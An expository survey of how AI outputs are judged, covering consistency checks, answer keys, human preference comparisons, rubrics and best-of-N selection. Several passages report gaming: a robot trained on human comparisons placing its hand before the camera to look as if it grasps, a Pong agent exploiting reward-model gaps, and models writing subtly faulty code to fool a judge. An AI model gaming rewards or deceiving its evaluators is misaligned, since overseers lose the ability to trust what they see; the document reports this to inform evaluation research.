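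Some of the checks are easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues mention that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes three of the ten, but by their definitions it passes seven. For example, its answers for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and rewording a question never changes its answer. It fails the rule about the chance of both P and Q, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. It also fails a three-event version of that rule and the rule about the chance that at least one of two events happens. The first two of these failed rules had the highest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions when the researchers measured violations by the bettor's profit.

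Even all ten rules together would not be enough. Suppose a forecaster calculates every probability from a detailed model of politics that greatly overstates how popular incumbents are. Its forecasts will be perfectly consistent with each other, but it will repeatedly get elections wrong. This can happen because the laws of probability limit which forecasts can be combined but allow almost any forecast for a single event.

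This follows from Fluri's definition. Correct answers must satisfy Q, so answers that break Q can't all be correct. But many sets of wrong answers also satisfy Q, and a checker who knows only that the answers are consistent can't tell these sets from correct ones. She can rule out more of them by adding independent relations, such as the second sine identity, but she can't rule out a systematic error that satisfies every relation she knows. The same limit applies to moral views, which can be coherent and still mistaken.

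Training a model to pass consistency checks makes the problem worse, because answering 50% is easier than learning about the world. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model invent new checks that the first is likely to fail. This would make shortcuts harder to find, but the second model could still only use relations that somebody can state.

### UQ and 500 unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and several other institutions, tried to evaluate models on questions with no known answer. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network run on volunteer replies. They kept questions that were at least two years old, had attracted many readers and votes, and had no replies, which left 33,916. Language models then removed questions that looked vague, easy or a matter of opinion, leaving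 7,685. Human reviewers chose the final 500, mostly in science and mathematics, with others on subjects such as history and science fiction.

Some of the questions may have been unsolved only because nobody had tried very hard. Identifying a half-remembered novel from its plot, for example, can take a long search without being a deep problem.

Nie and colleagues had no answer key, so they used language models to screen the answers before any human expert saw them. They call these systems validators because they are meant to reject wrong answers, not to prove that an answer is right. Their main design has three stages. A model first infers the question from the answer alone and compares it with the real question. It then checks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The model repeats its judgement three times at each stage,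 and the answer passes that stage only if all three verdicts are favourable.

The first stage tests only for consistency, so a wrong answer can pass it. If someone asks when the Battle of Hastings took place and a model replies that it took place in 1067, anyone could reconstruct the question from that reply, even though the battle took place in 1066.

The researchers needed questions with known answers to find out which validators worked. They used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions with an answer key, and hid the key from the validators. They also set aside 30 Stack Exchange questions that already had accepted answers. The method for judging answers to unsolved questions therefore depended on solved ones.

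The most precise validator combined two models. The published rates imply that 65 of the 500 exam answers were correct, and that this validator passed 40 answers, of which 16 were correct. Its verdicts were right 85.4% of the time, while rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time. The validator is still useful to an expert who reads only the answers it passes, because 40% of those are correct, compared with 13% of all the answers. However, she will miss the other 49 correct answers.

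The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, produced answers that passed the validator for 75 of the 500 unsolved questions, or 15%. Together, the models produced passing answers to 144 questions. Experts, some of whom had posted the original questions, managed to check the answers to 91 of these and found correct answers to 10, six of which were in mathematics.

The real proportion may be higher. It is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so the answers that experts got through first were disproportionately wrong. The share would be 7% (10 out of 144) if the answers to the other 53 questions were all wrong, and 44% if they were all right.

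Many of the wrong answers cited books or papers that don't exist. The validator missed these because its models reasoned about the text without looking anything up.

On harder questions, a smaller share of the answers a validator passes will also be right, even if it passes correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, because there are fewer correct answers. On the exam, the two-model validator passed about 25% of the correct answers and 5.5% of the wrong ones. If only 15 of the 500 answers had been correct, instead of 65, it would have passed about 4 correct answers and 27 wrong ones at those rates, so only about one in eight of its passes would have been right.

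The two rates may also vary. GPT-4o, an older model, got no answers past the validator, so wrong answers from different models don't have the same chance of passing. Nie and colleagues could measure the rates on the exam because they had its answer key, but they had to ask people to check the answers to the unsolved questions.

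## Judging with and without an answer key

Nie and colleagues needed an exam with an answer key to find out which of their validators worked. Other researchers study how seeing the correct answer affects a judge's accuracy, by having the judge grade the same outputs with and without it. Most of these judges are language models, because developers already rely on them to grade far more outputs than people could read.

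### How much a reference answer helps

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. It scores a judge by balanced accuracy, the average of how often the judge is right about correct outputs and how often it is right about wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, however many of the outputs are correct. The judge scored 64.5% with no help, 85.2% when the researchers supplied background knowledge, and 91.9% when they supplied the reference answer instead.

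The reference helps partly because a correct answer repeats it, so the judge can accept the answer by doing little more than comparing two phrases. The background knowledge produced about three quarters as much improvement without marking any phrase as the answer, though a careful reader may sometimes have found the answer there.

Krumdick and colleagues studied harder questions in *No Free Labels* (2025). People labelled 1,200 language model responses as correct or incorrect, including responses to new finance questions. One question asks for a comparison of three methods of reporting one company's ownership stake in another. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, model judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving the judges reference answers written by people brought their verdicts much closer to the human labels and made the judges favour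 their own answers less.

People can also grade outside their own field if they have a key. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, using the official answers and the relevant documents in place of specialised legal training. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they applied the key in the same way, but it doesn't show that the key was correct. A model judge was stricter. It rejected about 15% of the answers they accepted, for example because an accurate answer left out detail, and accepted only about 3% of those they rejected.

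A reference can also mislead a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gave a judge a reference for each of 310 summaries, and the judge marked more of the correct sentences as wrong than it did without one. The evidence is weak, since the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. But the effect is plausible, because a good summary may include facts that another good summary omits.

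### Marking proofs and writing them

Mathematics provides the best evidence on whether a judge must be able to solve a problem before it can check a solution. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 80 recent problems from olympiads and other competitions, most of which have no short final answer to compare with a key. Three leading models of the time wrote step-by-step solutions, and the study kept 200 of these, with 1,860 steps in all.

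Human experts, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking the steps and had the official solutions to refer to. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, followed from an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

Twenty-nine models then marked the same steps. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.3%, and its published scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 10% of the wrong ones. Weak judges generally failed by approving almost everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The human marker objected, but an open model acting as judge passed the step.

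The models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better judges, which fits the result in *No Free Labels*. But when the three models that had written the solutions marked their own work, they usually marked a larger share of the steps correctly than they had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying a solution tends to be easier than producing it, and that a judge may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

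This comparison sets a low bar. Suppose a solution has ten steps and six are correct. A judge that approves all ten is right about six, so its verification rate equals the solution's success rate even though it has checked nothing. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4's scores imply that it caught about 44% of wrong steps while passing nearly all the correct ones. On a solution that is half correct, about 71% of its verdicts would be right, well above the solution's 50% success rate, but it would still miss more than half of the errors.

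The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. *No Free Labels* compares a judge's verdicts on questions it can answer with its verdicts on questions it can't. *Hard2Verify* compares a model's average accuracy at marking steps with its average accuracy at writing them. A model can be better on average at marking steps than at writing them and still mark least accurately on problems it can't solve.

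The tasks also differ in how much a judge can check from the text alone. A proof contains its own argument, so a judge can test whether each line follows from the ones before. Spending more time on this seems to help. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, marked steps much better when it reasoned for longer, while a majority vote over as many as 16 of its short attempts brought no real improvement. An answer about accounting rules may contain only assertions, and a judge can't tell from these whether the rules are stated correctly, however long it studies them. The judge has to know the rules already or get them from another source.

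### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

It may still take less knowledge of a fact to judge an answer than to give one. Most people have failed to remember an actor's name and then recognised it at once in a list. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested whether language models are similar. They invented 150 facts, for instance that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained open models on sentences stating them. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was right.

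In all four model families, the models could recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answer faster than the ability to recognise it.

Commercial models show a similar gap on real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. When shown a score and asked whether it was right, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Suppose Alice remembers a score correctly, Bob remembers it wrongly, and they ask the model about each claim separately. If its two verdicts are independent, it will side with Alice alone

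0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time,

and with Bob alone 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time. It will accept both claims about 10% of the time and neither about 18%.

Random guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce a correct score, so the success rates for the two tasks are not directly comparable. But guessing would favour Bob as often as Alice.

Davidson and colleagues found a weakness in the models' recognition that their recall did not share. After being retrained on sentences that gave a new answer to an old question, the open models gave the new answer when asked the question, but they accepted either answer when shown it. The researchers found traces of this in commercial models, using the weekly American song chart. Those models were less likely to reject a false claim that a song held a certain chart position if the song had held that position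 a week earlier or later than if the claim named some other song from the top ten.

If a question has only one right answer, accepting two different answers is certainly a mistake. Someone who asked about only one of those answers would not notice the mistake.

### Judges that overrule the key

A judge may also disagree with the key because of what it already knows. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by deliberately putting wrong answers into the key. In a question about goalkeepers, they replaced the original answer, Gianluigi Buffon, with either a plausible alternative, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, or a random name from the same dataset, such as Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. They told the judges to grade by the key. Half the answers they graded matched it, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

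The table gives some of the results for a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original key | Random replacement | Original key | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The two original-key scores can differ because the judges also graded the replacement answers against the original key, and each test had its own replacements. The most common failure was to reject an answer that plainly matched the altered key. The judges could follow a key, since their accuracy hardly fell when the replacement was an answer they wrongly believed. They had more trouble when the replacement was a famous person rather than an obscure one, and with settled facts than with facts that change quickly.

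Firmer instructions helped GPT-4o only a little. On the science questions with random replacements, they reduced its loss of accuracy from 48.7 percentage points to 34.1. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points.

Lee and colleagues count all these verdicts as failures, because the judge's task was to apply the key. That is reasonable when the key is more reliable than the judge, for instance because it covers events after the judge's training. But a human examiner whose key listed Joyce John II as a goalkeeper would be right to question it. How far a judge should defer to a key depends on how often the key is wrong.

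### When the key is wrong

In physics, answer keys have often been wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined six benchmarks, each working within their own specialities. On four of the benchmarks, they looked only at questions where all of the attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were marked wrong. One of these four was HLE-Physics, the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The model failed 98 of them, and the physicists attributed 86 of those failures to the question or its reference answer.

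| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |

Some of the faulty grading came from programs that compared formulas too literally. A PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P, with a fourth resting on top. The model answered P/(3√6), and the answer in the key is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows that they are equal, but the grading program gave no credit. Other questions had no single answer. One in CritPt asks for the energy of a quantum system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

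After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on HLE-Physics over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The score rose because the physicists dropped the 86 faulty questions. The model was credited with about 96 answers out of 202 before the change and about 91 out of 116 after it. The physicists did not check the questions it had passed, where a faulty key might have given it undeserved credit.

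Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved a question correctly when the key was wrong, so the dropped questions were not just ones it couldn't do. Their results on CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, are better evidence. The physicists reviewed all 50 of its questions regardless of the model's answers, repaired 29, dropped one, and used the same grader before and after the changes. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

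Nie and colleagues tested their UQ validators against the key to Humanity's Last Exam, so they may have counted some correct answers as wrong.

A model's answers can also help experts find errors in their own work. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems and their solutions from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The organisers asked for numerical answers to avoid disputes over equivalent formulas. One problem originally required a formula for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light in a solid. The final version requires the rate at two stated masses.

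GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. The organisers looked more closely and consulted the physicists who had set those problems, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions all matched Astra's answers, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

The first comparison tested only whether the expert and the model agreed. When they disagreed, it could not show which was wrong, so someone had to go through the calculation again. The agreement that followed is good evidence because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so two separate calculations are unlikely to match by accident. It would be weaker evidence if an expert knew the model's answer and stopped looking for mistakes as soon as she reached it. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the two calculations may not always have been independent.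 If an expert and the model had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have rechecked them.

### When the key is incomplete

An answer key that contains only correct answers will still reject any good outputs it omits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied keys written by language models. In one test, they gave a model 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They asked it to judge each word separately and also to list all the words that satisfied the rule. They scored both tasks by F1, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when the model includes wrong words or misses right ones. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77 when judging single words and 0.48 when listing them.

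When asked to write the rule as a short program instead, the models produced programs that scored about 0.99. They could state the criterion almost perfectly and still fail to list the answers that met it. However, these models had to reply at once, and the problem can disappear when models have time to reason. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01.

Programming is harder because tasks are often described in ordinary prose, with no exact rule to copy. When four Qwen2.5 models wrote tests for programs from such descriptions, the tests rejected at least 94% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Many tests contained a wrong expected output or required something that was not in the description. More reasoning helped less reliably here, since it reduced the gap between judging and test-writing for Anthropic's Opus but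 did not help GPT-5.1.

Omissions are also hard to find afterwards. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in keys and had models review them, the models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer has to think of a missing word herself, since it isn't on the list for her to question.

The best remedy they found uses one known answer. They ran each set of tests on a program they already knew to be correct, and discarded the set if it rejected that program. Among the Qwen models' tests, this cut the share of correct programs wrongly rejected from 58–81% to about 5% or less. However, at least 60% of the test sets failed this check. Many of these needed only a correction. For one model, replacing the wrong expected outputs with the ones the known program produced raised the share that passed from 21% to 69%.

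### The question put to the judge

So far the judges have had the right question but lacked a good answer to compare with. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes what happens when the question itself is wrong. A family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies it. A language model explains that the application failed because the family's assets are too high. That is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be turned down because of the home.

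Arunkumar collected explanations like this from 20 models, using rules for welfare benefits and for access to computer systems. Because the rules are exact, a program can work out whether any change to the facts an explanation mentions would reverse the decision. Three model judges rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts mentioned would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall.

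The table shows how well each rating separated explanations that could help the applicant from those that couldn't. The figure, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen helpful explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unhelpful one, with ties counted as half. Rating explanations at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on them work? | Overall quality |
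|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges gave at least 84% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for truth, and they were also not good at detecting false reasons. Arunkumar also had a program check whether each explanation gave a reason that the rules had produced. Its results separated helpful explanations from unhelpful ones no better than guessing (AUROC 0.49), so even a perfect answer key for truth would not have shown which explanations were helpful.

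GPT-6 Luna did very well on the second question without being told which explanations worked. Once asked about the outcome, it could work out the answer from the case. The question also influenced the rating of overall quality that followed it. When Arunkumar asked for that rating in a separate conversation, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same explanations. Even then, the vague question about overall quality did far better than the one about truth.

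A well-chosen question is not enough for every judge, though. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67 on the question about outcomes and did better when asked about overall quality. Arunkumar could not have learned this from its ratings alone, and could tell which judges to trust only because a program had computed the right verdicts from the rules.

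## Recognising a good result without a stated criterion

Grading with an answer key or a well-chosen question requires someone to supply it, and for many goals nobody can. A choreographer may recognise a good leap but be unable to say what makes it good, so she can't write down criteria for an AI system to follow or use them to check its work. She can still say which of two leaps is better, and one of the main methods of training AI relies on such judgements.

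### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using numerical rewards that usually come from a formula written by a programmer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. One of its examples is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

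Hopper began by moving at random. From time to time one of the researchers watched two clips of its movements, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. She could also call them equal or say that she couldn't compare them. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and Hopper trained on the rewards that the model predicted. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The clips showed at most one hour of its roughly 70 hours of simulated practice.

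OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". For comparison, it includes a reward formula that took the researchers two hours to write. The formula multiplies backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height, the work its joints do and its backward movement. A robot trained on this formula also does backflips, but OpenAI found them much less elegant.

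The people who judged the flips' elegance had also trained the comparison-based robot to suit their own taste. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) counted flips instead, and the robot with a hand-written reward completed one more than the robot trained on human comparisons. That test was harder for the comparison method because it used only 350 human judgements. However, neither the flip count nor the hand-written reward measures elegance.

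To test whether comparisons can convey a goal accurately, Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a score, hid it from the system, and used it only to measure the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real score. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Enduro, a racing game, people's judgements worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q*bert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow.

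### How choices become a score

Let r(a) be the total reward that the model predicts for clip a. The model then predicts that a person will prefer a to b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses clip a is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. The calculation uses the Elo formula in different units, with clips in place of players and human choices in place of game results.

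To fit the rewards, the researchers compute a penalty for each comparison, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if she chose a and 1.31 if she chose b. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty, so a choice of b raises r(b) and lowers r(a).

People sometimes click the wrong clip, even when the better one is obvious. If the model rates clip a 10 points above clip b and the person picks b, the penalty is 10, so a single mistake can distort the rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of choices are random, which reduces the penalty to about 3.

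"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes training a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip by asking a person which of two video clips was better. The study used comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently. A reward model trained on these comparisons can then score behaviour that nobody has watched. The model serves as a criterion, but neither its makers nor the person who trained it can read that criterion, because it is stored in the connections of a neural network. Anyone who wanted to know what Hopper's reward model counts as a backflip could only try it on examples.

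The scores also become unreliable for behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to keep up endless rallies in the tennis-like game Pong, neither losing points nor scoring any. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the system later reaches situations no one has judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate and may give scores that are too high. If people keep comparing clips throughout training, they can see such behaviour and mark it down.

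### Criteria that change during grading

The backflip researcher knew what she was looking for throughout, but many people do not. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who build products with language models try to write automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote several tests for each. Meanwhile, the practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the tests that best matched their marks.

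The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Some added a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they had not imagined, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. For example, two practitioners had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

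The study appears to include both people discovering a criterion they already had and people making a new one. The model's instructions said not to extract hashtags. One practitioner took this to mean that the model should not list Nike at all if a tweet contained #Nike, while another accepted Nike as long as the # symbol was gone. EvalGen gave both of them the same test, which looked for the symbol. The first practitioner saw that the test was wrong only after grading several outputs. She probably would have rejected "Nike" from the beginning if anyone had asked, so grading helped her notice a criterion she already had. In contrast, nothing suggests that the two practitioners who changed "all" proper nouns to "most" had meant "most" all along. They may have decided how much to tolerate as they graded.

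If the criterion already exists and only has to be discovered, a specification written in advance can be wrong. The writer can correct it against a sample of outputs, regrade the early ones and expect to make fewer changes over time. If she instead creates the criterion as she grades, no specification written beforehand could have been right, because there was nothing yet for it to match. Her early grades were not mistakes, and a different set of outputs might have led her to a different standard. She can still settle in advance who decides on the criterion and when they must stop revising it.

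Someone could test which account fits better by giving similar people different outputs to grade first and checking whether they end up with the same criterion. Shankar and colleagues did not do this. They suspect that more time would not have settled the criteria, since the practitioners were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep changing how judges interpret a standard. They may be right, but a study of nine people who each used the tool for at most 40 minutes is too small and short to establish it.

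On either account, a person who relaxes her standard to suit the outputs may pass a model that should have failed. She can reduce this risk by settling the criterion on one batch of outputs and testing the model on a fresh batch. Letting graders change their minds also helps. One practitioner twice marked an output as bad when he didn't think it was, only to be consistent with his earlier marks.

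### Raters who would accept more than one verdict

People with settled criteria can still disagree about an output, and one person may find two verdicts equally reasonable. A rater deciding whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may think "yes" and "no" are both defensible, because her instructions don't mention sarcasm. Developers usually validate a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, and usually require each person to choose a single answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that requiring a single answer can lead developers to pick the wrong judge.

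If 50 raters think a comment is plainly toxic and 50 think it plainly is not, their ratings split 50–50. The ratings of 100 raters who all consider both answers reasonable and toss a coin would split about the same way, even though these raters don't disagree. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the raters' real views from forced choices unless the options cover every combination, for instance by including a "maybe" for people who would accept both. They recommend asking raters to tick every answer they find reasonable.

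They tried both approaches with 8 commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Forced choices sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 30% worse than the one their own method selected. On a collection of online comments, the usual method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh, but Mistral Small was the best judge once the researchers allowed for comments with more than one reasonable rating.

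That result depends heavily on how people would have answered a question they were never asked. The original ratings included the option "not toxic or hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how often people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". They tried several rates in a comparison of five judges on these comments. When they assumed a rate of 0%, Claude's decisions about which comments to remove matched people's decisions 61% of the time, while Mistral Small's matched 6% of the time. When they assumed 40%, Claude's matched 42% of the time and Mistral Small's matched 100%.

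Guerdan and colleagues would leave borderline cases to whoever uses the judge. The moderator of a children's website might remove any comment that could reasonably be read as toxic, while the moderator of a political forum might keep such comments. Raters can report that a comment is borderline, but whether to remove it depends on the site's purpose, which only the moderator can decide.

### Writing the criterion down as a rubric

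A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge applies to an output, such as whether a story has a clear plot. Developers use rubrics to specify, at least partly, what they would otherwise only recognise as good, and it matters who chooses the criteria. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues compared four criteria they had chosen for product descriptions with nine from a fully automatic system. Tests based on their four criteria caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while tests based on the other nine caught 49%. Each set of tests also wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions.

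Training on a rubric is harder than grading with one, because the model learns to satisfy the rubric. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, first trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write stories that scored well on a fixed rubric. Its scores rose steadily to near the maximum, but the share of its stories that a stronger model preferred to the untrained model's did not improve consistently. Some stories repeated phrases or contained stray words in other languages.

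The researchers then had a frozen copy of the original model compare eight stories with each other instead of giving each one a mark, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. They also introduced the criteria one at a time, 100 training steps apart. The newest criterion got half the weight and the older ones shared the rest equally, so with five criteria, each older one counted for 1/8.

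| Measure | Fixed rubric | Criteria added one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Stories preferred to the untrained model's, judged by GPT-5.2 | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Improvement on HealthBench, a test of health advice | 8.3% | 14.6% |
| Improvement on the HealthBench questions with criteria that several medical professionals had validated | 7.5% | 25.4% |

Three professional annotators also preferred the new stories to those from the untrained model 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than another model's judgment, though it still measures only how good the stories seem to readers. That may be enough for stories, but health advice can seem good to a reader and still harm her.

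Comparing outputs in pairs helped a great deal with stories and only a little with health advice. Motwani and colleagues think this is because a judge can check a criterion such as "lists all side effects" against a single answer, while "has a clear plot" is easier to apply when comparing two stories. If so, a rubric for stories still relies on the judge's ability to recognise quality, and the written criterion mainly directs the judge's attention.

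One experiment trained the model on a single criterion, such as plot or character. The stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Because each criterion is a useful guide only for a while, Motwani and colleagues switch to a new one after about 100 steps. People still have to write these criteria. The reported improvement continues until about step 1,300, which is about when the 13 criteria run out, so it is unclear what happens after that.

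### Choosing the output that scores best

Selecting outputs can put pressure on a judge, as training can. In best-of-N, a developer generates many outputs, has a judge score them and keeps the one with the highest score. Motwani and colleagues use this method to define the generation-verification gap. A model has a gap if the output it selects from several of its own is better on average than a single attempt. Even a model that judges only slightly better than chance would meet this definition.

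Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out how much a judge of a given accuracy gains. Measure both the judge's scores and the outputs' true quality in standard deviations above average, and assume that they follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. A perfect judge has ρ = 1, and a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality has ρ = 0. Then

true gain = ρ × E[max of N],

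where E[max of N] is the highest score to expect among N outputs. To see why, split the true quality of an output into two parts:

quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z stands for everything about the output that the judge's score doesn't reflect. Z averages zero and is independent of the score. Choosing the highest score therefore tells us nothing about Z, which still averages zero in the winner, and only ρ times the winning score remains.

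The highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is ρ = 0.5, the true quality of the top-scoring output is about 1.25 standard deviations above average, roughly what a perfect judge would get by choosing from six outputs. With 1,000 outputs, the top score rises to 3.24 and the true quality to 1.62. Choosing from more outputs gives a better result, but the judge also overrates that result by more.

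In practice, unlike in this model, the chosen output can get worse as N grows, because the formula assumes that the highest-scoring outputs follow the same pattern as ordinary ones. For example, a teacher who grades essays by length may find that the longer ones in her class are usually better, since weak students run out of things to say. But the longest of 10,000 essays is probably full of padding. If students learn how she grades, most of the other essays will soon be padded too, and the correlation she measured in earlier essays may no longer hold.

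*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that a simple model which read only surface form reproduced 67.4% of human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Agreement with people at that level is therefore poor evidence that a judge has understood the answers. The paper proposes a better test: a judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged and reverse it when a small edit changes that quality.

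Reddy M and Karmakar tested selection among short computer programs, whose quality can be measured by running them. One judge ran the programs, and the other predicted their quality from surface features. With 2,048 candidates, the first judge's choices matched 83% of the test cases. The second judge's choices improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse, matching only 10% of test cases at 2,048, although the scores it gave them kept rising. In a richer programming language, the quality of a similar judge's choices levelled off instead of declining, and a stronger judge's choices kept improving up to 4,096 candidates.

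Correlation predicted these results poorly. In the richer language, a judge with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of the quality a perfect judge did. Language models judging real code had a correlation of 0.12 but achieved 74% when choosing from 32 candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar explain that selection depends on how a judge ranks the best candidates, which a correlation across all candidates can hide. Part of the 74% may come from easy problems, since it includes the quality an average candidate already had.

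Selection can go wrong even when nobody writes a deceptive output. When the researchers asked a model to write subtly faulty code that would fool the judge, most of the code worked. But among 32 honest attempts at a problem, the one the judge overrated most got a score that was, on average, 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used the true test results to find that attempt, and a developer who picked the attempt with the highest score would not always choose it. Still, the more attempts she generates, the more likely one is to fool the judge by accident.

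### Errors that the judge shares

In these experiments, the best remedy was to check some of the selected outputs and retrain the judge on the results. In the simplest programming language, checking 150 programs the judge had selected improved it more than checking 1,500 random ones. This fits what happened in Pong, where people had to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changed.

The two remedies differ, however. Running a program shows whether it works, while another human comparison shows only what a person prefers. More comparisons can therefore correct a reward model that predicts people's preferences wrongly, but not people's own mistaken judgments. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people watching approved, and more comparisons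 of the same kind of video would have reinforced the trick. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

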